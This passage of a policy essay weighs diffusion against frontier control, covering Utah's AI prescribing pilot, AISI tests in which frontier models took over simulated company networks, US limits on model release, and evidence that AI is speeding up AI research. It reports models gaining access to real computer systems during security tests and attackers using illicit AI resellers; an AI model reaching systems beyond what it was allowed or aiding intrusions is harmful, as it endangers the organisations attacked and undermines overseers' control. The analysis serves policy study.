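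Agreement is an imperfect measure. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. They also judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it failed to ask about an important symptom. However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which makes the 91 percent figure less worrying.

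The state's medical licensing board learned of Doctronic's agreement only after the state had signed it, and in April the board asked for the pilot to be suspended. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The state continued the pilot but set up a working group with the board, and Nolla consulted the board before its own launch. Officials also tightened the condition for letting Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions without prior approval, from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines, because safe renewals of one kind of drug are weak evidence that the AI can safely renew another.

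TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises a commentary in which Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", where a company changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Evidence from each stage is valid only for the version tested, so a large update to Nolla's model should probably send the app back to an earlier stage.

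### What 500 patients can reveal

A small pilot is good at finding common problems. If the app truly agreed with physicians only 90 percent of the time, it would have about a 6 percent chance of agreeing with them in at least 95 of its first 100 cases. A clearly inadequate system would probably fail at the first stage, when physicians could still stop its mistakes from reaching patients.

Rare harms are much harder to find. If a harm affects each patient independently with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once among n patients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance among 500 patients is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent, so the pilot would probably miss it.

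| Frequency of the harm | 100 patients | 500 patients | 3,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

Seeing no harm in 500 patients is still informative. If the true rate of harm were higher than about 1 in 167, the chance of that result would be below 5 percent. That may be enough reassurance when the harm is a mild rash, but not when it is death or when millions of people take the medicine.

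These figures also hold only if somebody recognises the harm. A patient will notice a burning rash, but may not notice that the app mistook another skin disease for acne. In the third stage, reviewers will find such a mistake only if it falls in their sample. If they sample 10 percent of prescriptions, the company would have to issue about 30,000 before they had a 95 percent chance of catching an unreported error that occurs once in 1,000.

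When a state runs many pilots, the rule against serious adverse events can stop some and pass others that are equally dangerous. Utah recently had about 40 proposals for new pilots. Suppose it approved them all, each treated 500 patients, and each system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000. On average, about 16 pilots would record at least one serious harm and stop, while the other 24 would pass. Across all 40, about 20 patients would be harmed, enough for investigators to start looking for shared causes. Reports that the state can compare across companies are therefore more useful than a clean record at any one of them.

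The pilot also has no comparison group. If 2 percent of Nolla's patients had side effects, the state would not know whether the rate is lower among dermatologists' patients, or how many people would otherwise have gone untreated. Randomly assigning some volunteers to an ordinary telehealth appointment would answer both questions better than adding more stages to the pilot. About three months after the Doctronic pilot launched, the state's office said it did not yet have robust evidence of that pilot's benefits.

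### Do safety rules slow adoption?

There is little direct evidence on whether safety rules slow the spread of AI, as officials often assume, or speed it up by building trust, as supporters of regulation often reply. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that misuse and malfunctions "can erode trust and impede adoption". That is plausible and gives a reason to expect good rules to help adoption, but it is not a measurement of their effect.

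International comparisons are only weak evidence of how regulation affects adoption. Chatbot use grew quickly in China under its filing requirement. Microsoft estimates that in late 2025 a larger share of people used AI in Ireland, France and Spain than in the United States, although the EU's AI Act was already in force. But the Act's high-risk duties had not begun, and they barely affect chatbot use, which is mostly what the estimates measure.

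In Utah, safety conditions made adoption possible, because state law would otherwise have stopped the app from prescribing. Doctronic's founders said they chose the state partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox". They have also talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming have programmes similar to Utah's. A company that can choose between states might pick the most careful one, to impress doctors and insurers, or the most lenient. So far Utah has added conditions as its programme has grown, but it has had few serious competitors.

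Who pays to comply with a rule may matter as much as how strict the rule is. If testing and documenting a hiring tool costs €300,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers can recover that by charging each €300, while a company that builds its own tool has to pay the whole amount. Duties like these would slow adoption less if most small firms bought tools that someone else had already tested. They would also favour large vendors, which is a real drawback in a young market.

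December 2027 should provide better evidence, because the high-risk duties for hiring will take effect on the same day across the EU. Researchers could compare how the use of hiring tools changes after that date with how it changes in countries outside the EU, or with changes in uses of AI that the duties do not cover. They would need to start collecting figures well beforehand, since many companies may buy early to avoid the rules.

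## Frontier models that can hack, and control over their release

A hospital that follows every rule for its own AI systems, or uses no AI at all, can still lose its patient records to an attacker who uses AI. Older technology such as email and office networks is enough to expose it, and most economies adopted that technology long ago. Low AI adoption therefore gives a country little protection against these attacks.

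Models that can hack are a harder case for a diffusion-centred strategy than chatbots or hiring tools, because only the attacker has to adopt the model. The attacker needs just one capable model and some money to run it, and a single unknown flaw can expose thousands of organisations that use the same software.

The danger from a model that can hack depends on how much of an attack it can carry out alone and whether ordinary defences stop it. In 2026 AISI, the British government's testing institute, published evidence on both.

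### The tests in April and December

AISI builds simulated company networks, gives a model a goal, and records how far it gets without human help. Attacking one network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring it to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Anthropic's model became the first to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level exercises, which test single skills. No model could solve any of these exercises before April 2025.

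The Last Ones was an easy target because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gave it access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against good defences.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Earlier networks had contained a weakness for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted way in.

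| Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve successes in a row are also fairly strong evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate below 78 percent on this network would have less than a 5 percent chance of such a streak.

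The conditions still favoured the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real company networks.

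Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI did not let a human expert steer them, and it thinks expert guidance, a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. Zero Energy also lacked the forgotten old equipment that makes many real networks easier to attack. The results make it likely that a few hundred dollars would buy a serious attack on an organisation with reasonable defences and nobody watching for intruders, but they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a well-guarded bank.

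Rapid improvement shortens any period of safety. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

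According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards much of this hacking ability as a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently. This is awkward for any government that wants the benefits of wide adoption, because the model most useful to a country's programmers is probably also among the best at hacking.

### Safeguards and accidents

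AISI switched off the Astra models' safeguards for its tests, so the results show what someone could do with a stolen copy or an open-weight model of the same ability, not what an ordinary customer can do.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. OpenAI had already launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November with that rating, relying on safeguards to prevent misuse.

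OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker can keep rephrasing a request, but a long attack needs many useful answers, and each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

Models can also cause trouble before anyone decides whether to release them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models built by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic gained access to real computer systems during security tests. Most used basic methods to get in. Restricting which customers can use a model does not prevent accidents during testing; that requires rules on how developers and evaluators isolate the models they test.

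### Washington's response

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

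Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. A Treasury-led clearinghouse is to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Department of Homeland Security is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. This part of the order resembles a diffusion-centred strategy because it treats small organisations' ability to use a technology as a matter of national security.

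The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agencies must rely on existing budgets and that the Treasury had made no specific request to fund the clearinghouse in 2027.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took the much stronger step of applying export controls, which it normally uses for goods such as chips, to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), which describes Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, perhaps because a company cannot easily check the nationality of every customer. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

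The department could do this because Anthropic runs the models on servers it controls. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

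### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner is a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. His article for the center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government decides which models need review, who gets them early and when the public may have them, and companies that might resist have seen what happened to Anthropic. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Outsiders still did not know which models it covered by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare.

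Critics with different politics reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary system of preapproval. The word "licence" is still debatable, because OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, and a company that wants government contracts has several reasons to agree. Conner's case depends on one clear act of compulsion and a reasonable guess about how it affected everyone else.

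Just Security argued in June that the administration could not impose mandatory licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new one. Export control law gave the Commerce Department a statutory basis for its action against Anthropic, but using that law to review every new model would require a very broad reading of it.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, including mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. He worries most about favouritism. Under a secret process, a president could give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company's release while a competitor in which the president had invested went ahead. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise: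 keep the detailed tests classified but publish the level of computing power or ability that triggers a review.

RANE, a risk consultancy, warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. On Ding's theory, a delay of 12 or 19 days is trivial. The unpredictability could do more damage. A foreign hospital that builds its records system on an American model needs to know that the model will still work next month, and many African developers already value models that nobody in Washington can switch off. A published rule with a 30-day wait would probably do less harm to adoption abroad than a shorter ban imposed without warning.

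### Using the delay

Supporters of diffusion can accept that one person with a frontier model may do great harm before the model is widely adopted, and still doubt that controls on frontier models will prevent this for long. Other developers soon build models with the same abilities at a lower cost, and some publish the weights.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, developed this argument in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first model with a new ability is usually very expensive to build. Better methods and cheaper computing then lower the cost, so more people could build or run an equivalent every year. A government that tried to stop the ability from spreading, as governments do with nuclear weapons, would have to police ever smaller amounts of computing. Toner thought this would become impractical and oppressive.

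She proposed that society prepare during the limited time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she called an "adaptation buffer". Tests of frontier models provide the warning. Restricting a model's release is useful in this scheme only because of the preparation it allows.

Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had given a fuller account of such preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an ability once it has spread to a given extent. Measures can make harmful use less likely, stop it from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. For a hospital facing hackers, these could be, for example, prosecuting criminals, repairing software, and keeping backups and paper procedures, respectively.

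Trump's order contains measures of the first two kinds. It directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes involving AI, and the clearinghouse is supposed to speed up repairs. The order includes almost nothing on recovery, even though a hospital that can restore its systems in a day would suffer much less from a successful attack.

### How long repairs take

A software fix doesn't protect customers until they install it. Microsoft released a fix for one Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, according to the National Audit Office. The attackers had adapted a tool that hackers stole from the NSA. The NSA now takes part in the new clearinghouse, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting so much sensitive data in federal systems could attract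 attackers.

Larger datasets show that slow repair is normal. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8 percent were still open after a year. Bitsight, a company that scans networks from the outside, found in 2024 that the median repair time for such flaws was 174 days. Bitsight's figure may better reflect small organisations, because Verizon's data came from organisations that were already scanning their own systems for flaws.

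The security company Mandiant estimated that in 2023 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of five days after the release of a fix, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019.

Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months. Suppose an open-weight equivalent arrives after 150 days, and defenders spend the first 60 finding flaws and writing fixes. Customers then have 90 days to install the fixes. If customers fix the same fraction of the remaining flaws each day, the share still open after t days is 0.5^(t/h), where h is the number of days needed to fix half.

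| Days to fix half | Still open after 90 days | Still open after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 174 (Bitsight) | 70% | 62% |
| 55 (Verizon) | 32% | 22% |
| 27.5 (twice as fast as Verizon's figure) | 10% | 5% |

Based on Verizon's figure, restricting the model for another month would reduce the share of open flaws from 32 to 22 percent, while installing fixes twice as fast would reduce it to 10 percent. To reach 10 percent through restriction alone, a government would have to hold back every equivalent model, including foreign ones, for three more months. The formula also underestimates how many flaws remain after a year at Verizon's pace, predicting 1 percent when the true figure was 8 percent. Some of those are probably in machines that nobody maintains, so more time would not get them fixed.

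The 30 days in Trump's order are enough for officials to test a model and start looking for flaws, but far too few for most organisations to install the fixes. The 19 days when Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were unavailable gave them even less time. The more useful period for fixing flaws comes afterwards, when trusted partners have a model and the public does not, but the order doesn't set a length for it.

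### Were the months after April well spent?

The evidence from Britain is mixed. By September software makers had issued fixes at record rates, and officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. He credited AI with speeding up discovery and repair but warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Fixes also take work to install, and a hospital with two technicians cannot install hundreds at once.

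Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed hacking software combined with cheap open models or with access to AI services bought from illegal resellers, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

This partly supports the diffusion side. The harm officials can see comes from widely available models and neglected maintenance, so restricting the newest model would not have prevented it. But that harm is weak evidence about what the newest models will do, since few attackers may have had unrestricted access to them. The models that solved Zero Energy did their own research to find a way in. Repairing known flaws would not be enough against an attacker with that ability. Organisations would also need people or systems that detect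 and respond to intruders.

Such defences spread slowly, for reasons consistent with Ding's account of diffusion. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can put AI to work more freely than defenders can, and quotes a security researcher's maxim that attackers have technical problems while defenders have political ones. A criminal can run an AI agent on someone else's network and accept any damage it does, but a hospital has to decide who may shut down a ward's computers for an update and whether to trust an AI system to do it. The agencies and advisers that help small organisations adopt AI could also help them with defence, so diffusion capacity may be as important for security as for growth.

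Defenders who get a new model before its release can start finding and fixing flaws before others can. If only large American companies have this access, they can repair their own products, which helps customers everywhere, but a foreign power company cannot use the model to check systems it built itself. Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents sharing models with other governments. Some sharing has continued, as AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November before its release. Most countries have no such institute, and a ban on foreign users takes away a tool their defenders could have used.

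Restricting release also gains time only if it covers every comparable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview in AISI's tests within weeks, so limits on Anthropic alone would have achieved little. A government could end the restricted period when organisations have installed most of the important fixes or when an equivalent open-weight model appears, whichever comes first. To judge the first condition, it would need regular figures on how many hospitals and utilities have installed the fixes. Collecting those figures is much easier than estimating what the next model will be able to do.

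## AI that speeds up AI research

Models that can do AI research might seriously weaken Ding's account of national advantage, whereas models that can hack are dangerous but leave it largely intact. A steam engine could not design a better steam engine, so a country that adopted steam late faced a leader whose technology improved at an ordinary pace. If AI does much of the work of improving AI, the country with the best model also has the best help in building the next one, and a lead of a few months could grow.

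The same models might shorten adoption, because an AI agent that can do the work of Ding's engineers would arrive together with the model.

### Runaway progress or a normal technology

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the case for focusing on frontier AI. They argue that a developer with one AI that does research as well as the best people can run thousands of copies and perhaps make a decade of progress in a year. The state that controlled the result might dominate all others, so before the project succeeded, rivals would spy on it, sabotage it or, in the extreme, attack its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this threat to deter governments from racing for sole control, and they call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also want states to guard advanced chips and model weights closely.

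The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

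The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. They changed their minds less than three months later for several reasons, the biggest being a study of one company.

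Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, made the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that different factors limit how fast each step can happen. The limits are tightest where mistakes could do serious harm. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

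Narayanan and Kapoor, like Toner, prefer resilience to limiting who has the technology. They think such limits are hard to enforce and that they concentrate AI in a few companies, so one failure can affect everybody. They would rather strengthen defences, improve accident reporting and keep many developers in the market.

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems appeared, and that governments should watch for secret acceleration of AI research. So part of their dispute is now the factual question of whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

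### Inside Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for such a speed-up at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

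The public evidence comes mainly from an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

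Outsiders cannot check METR's central judgement that it saw no obstacle to further acceleration. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that most of the evidence METR found most informative was redacted. The redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR also found that AI could not yet, without human help, make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

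### Other laboratories

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory credited its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown in between, but Kavukcuoglu made his claim in an interview, whereas the October finding rests on measurements.

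Data from OpenAI suggest that AI progress has accelerated. The company published figures on how well 13 of its models predict unseen code, using a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. More computing power or better training data could also produce such a fall, so the figures are stronger evidence that progress has sped up than of why it has. They also concern code, where AI has been improving quickly anyway.

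### Long tasks and good judgement

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model completes it with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

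The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but plausible errors in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

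Agents do less well on everyday research. At OpenAI, they completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A 27-hour horizon is roughly 7 to 14 times as long as those tasks. The agents were good at checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison for tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He acknowledges that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even if these objections explain part of the gap, benchmark extrapolations are a poor guide to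 how much of a laboratory's work AI can take over.

Researchers also need to choose what to work on. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew conclusions from the results. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

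Models did worse in two other tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

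These results are consistent if AI judges well when an experiment can quickly show whether a choice was right, and badly when only an experienced person can tell. Much AI research offers that quick feedback, because a training run produces a score. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for hospitals and law firms than for AI laboratories.

### Whether each improvement speeds up the next

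A laboratory could double its speed once and then continue at the new pace. Runaway acceleration requires each improvement to produce a larger one. Progress accelerates if successive rounds improve models by 10, 12 and 14.4 percent, but fades if the gains are 10, 8 and 6.4 percent. In the second case, the gains never add up to more than 50 percentage points.

Tom Davidson breaks this feedback loop into stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had assumed. He is less sure about the second, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Laboratories have roughly doubled their speed without reaching that limit, which counts against the strictest versions of the objection,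 but a shortage of chips may still hold them back later. *TasteVal* is relevant because an AI that picks better experiments gets more from the same chips.

If chips become the limit on AI research, the country with more of them will probably keep its lead. That would be a stronger argument for American chip controls than any effect they have had so far.

### Agents and the shortage of skills

Hao Chen told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that frontier breakthroughs are arguably the "most important upstream variable" in the contest, but that they do not lead to wide use by themselves. He gave the example of Tesla, which has perhaps the most advanced self-driving system in the world but needed years of work in factories and with suppliers to mass-produce competitive cars.

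Agents could still remove some obstacles to adoption. Preparing drawings took the metal factory in Qingdao a year, and an agent might soon do much of that work in weeks. But it would not settle who pays for a defective panel or give an owner a reason to replace a press before it wears out. Agents are therefore likely to speed up adoption most in software and office work, and least where equipment lasts for decades or a mistake can kill someone.

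### A model of two countries

Suppose country A gets every new AI capability six months before country B, and use grows at a steady rate in both countries. Country A takes ten years to put a capability to full use. Country B takes six and a half, so it reaches full use seven years after A first got the capability, three years sooner than A.

If all capabilities are worth the same, a country's average delay is the midpoint between first and full use, which is 5 years for A and 3.75 for B. B gets 1.25 more years of full use from each capability, so it gains more despite starting later.

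Newer capabilities may be worth more than older ones. The share of the value of all capabilities invented so far that a country has in use is then:

U = e^(−gL) × (1 − e^(−gD)) / (gD)

- L is the number of years before the country gets a capability, 0 for A and 0.5 for B.
- D is the number of years it takes to spread one, 10 for A and 6.5 for B.
- g is the growth rate of the value of new capabilities, expressed as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

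The first factor accounts for the value lost by getting a capability late, and the rest accounts for the value lost by spreading it slowly. With growth of 10 percent a year, country A has 64 percent of the value in use and country B has 71 percent. The table shows which country is ahead, and by how much, as growth speeds up and as agents shorten adoption times in both.

| Yearly growth in value | Original adoption times | Half the original times | A quarter of the original times |
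|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | B by 10% | B by 3% | A by 1% |
| 50 percent | B by 19% | B by 6% | A by 5% |
| Doubling | B by 8% | Almost equal | A by 12% |
| Tripling | A by 13% | A by 15% | A by 27% |

Shorter adoption times can make A gain more than B even if the frontier does not change. When all capabilities are worth the same, this happens once adoption times fall below about two sevenths of their original length, which is just under three years for A. A faster frontier can also have this effect on its own, once the value of new capabilities grows by a factor of about 2.35 a year. Moderate growth helps B, because A adopts slowly and is always working with old capabilities. At very high growth, most of the value is in the newest capabilities, which B does not have yet.

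Lifland and colleagues expect the world to move towards the bottom of the table, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to stay near the upper left. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year, but a task that takes ten times as long is not necessarily worth ten times as much. Measuring economic value would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than collecting another year of benchmark scores.

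The model keeps A's lead fixed at six months, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear a growing lead. If value grew 10 percent a year and adoption times stayed as they were, A would need a lead of about a year and a half to draw level. If value doubled every year, A would need a little over seven months.

Theft could prevent A from keeping its lead. Lifland and colleagues, the forecasters who expect the fastest progress, also think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the weights. B would then get the technology almost as soon as A, and B's faster adoption would matter more.

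The model also omits military surprise, monopoly profits and the chips B needs to run what it adopts. Because all use counts as beneficial, the model measures advantage without accounting for danger.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, then proposed a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

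Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He would also require developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed his September call.

The waiting period suits a country that competes on adoption. It restricts the use of a model to build its successor, so a hospital or factory could in principle start using the model in the meantime. Such a rule does little harm if the forecasters are wrong about automated research, and it applies at the most dangerous point if they are right.

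Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei's company could afford compliance more easily than a new competitor could, but a rule that applies only to much stronger models would affect few newcomers. Lifland and colleagues want to go further. They think an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement would be ideal, because companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher.

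A developer that decides alone when it has reached a threshold has an obvious reason to decide late, and Anthropic's dealings with METR support the case for outside evaluators. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For instance, the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low too, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

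Evaluators also need to know what a laboratory does with any time it gains. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's autumn study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Without such a check, outsiders cannot tell whether a slower pace produces more safety work.

In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It added that, despite the benefits, rapid self-improvement was not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that the decision should depend partly on democratic choices.

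### What a government thinks it would lose

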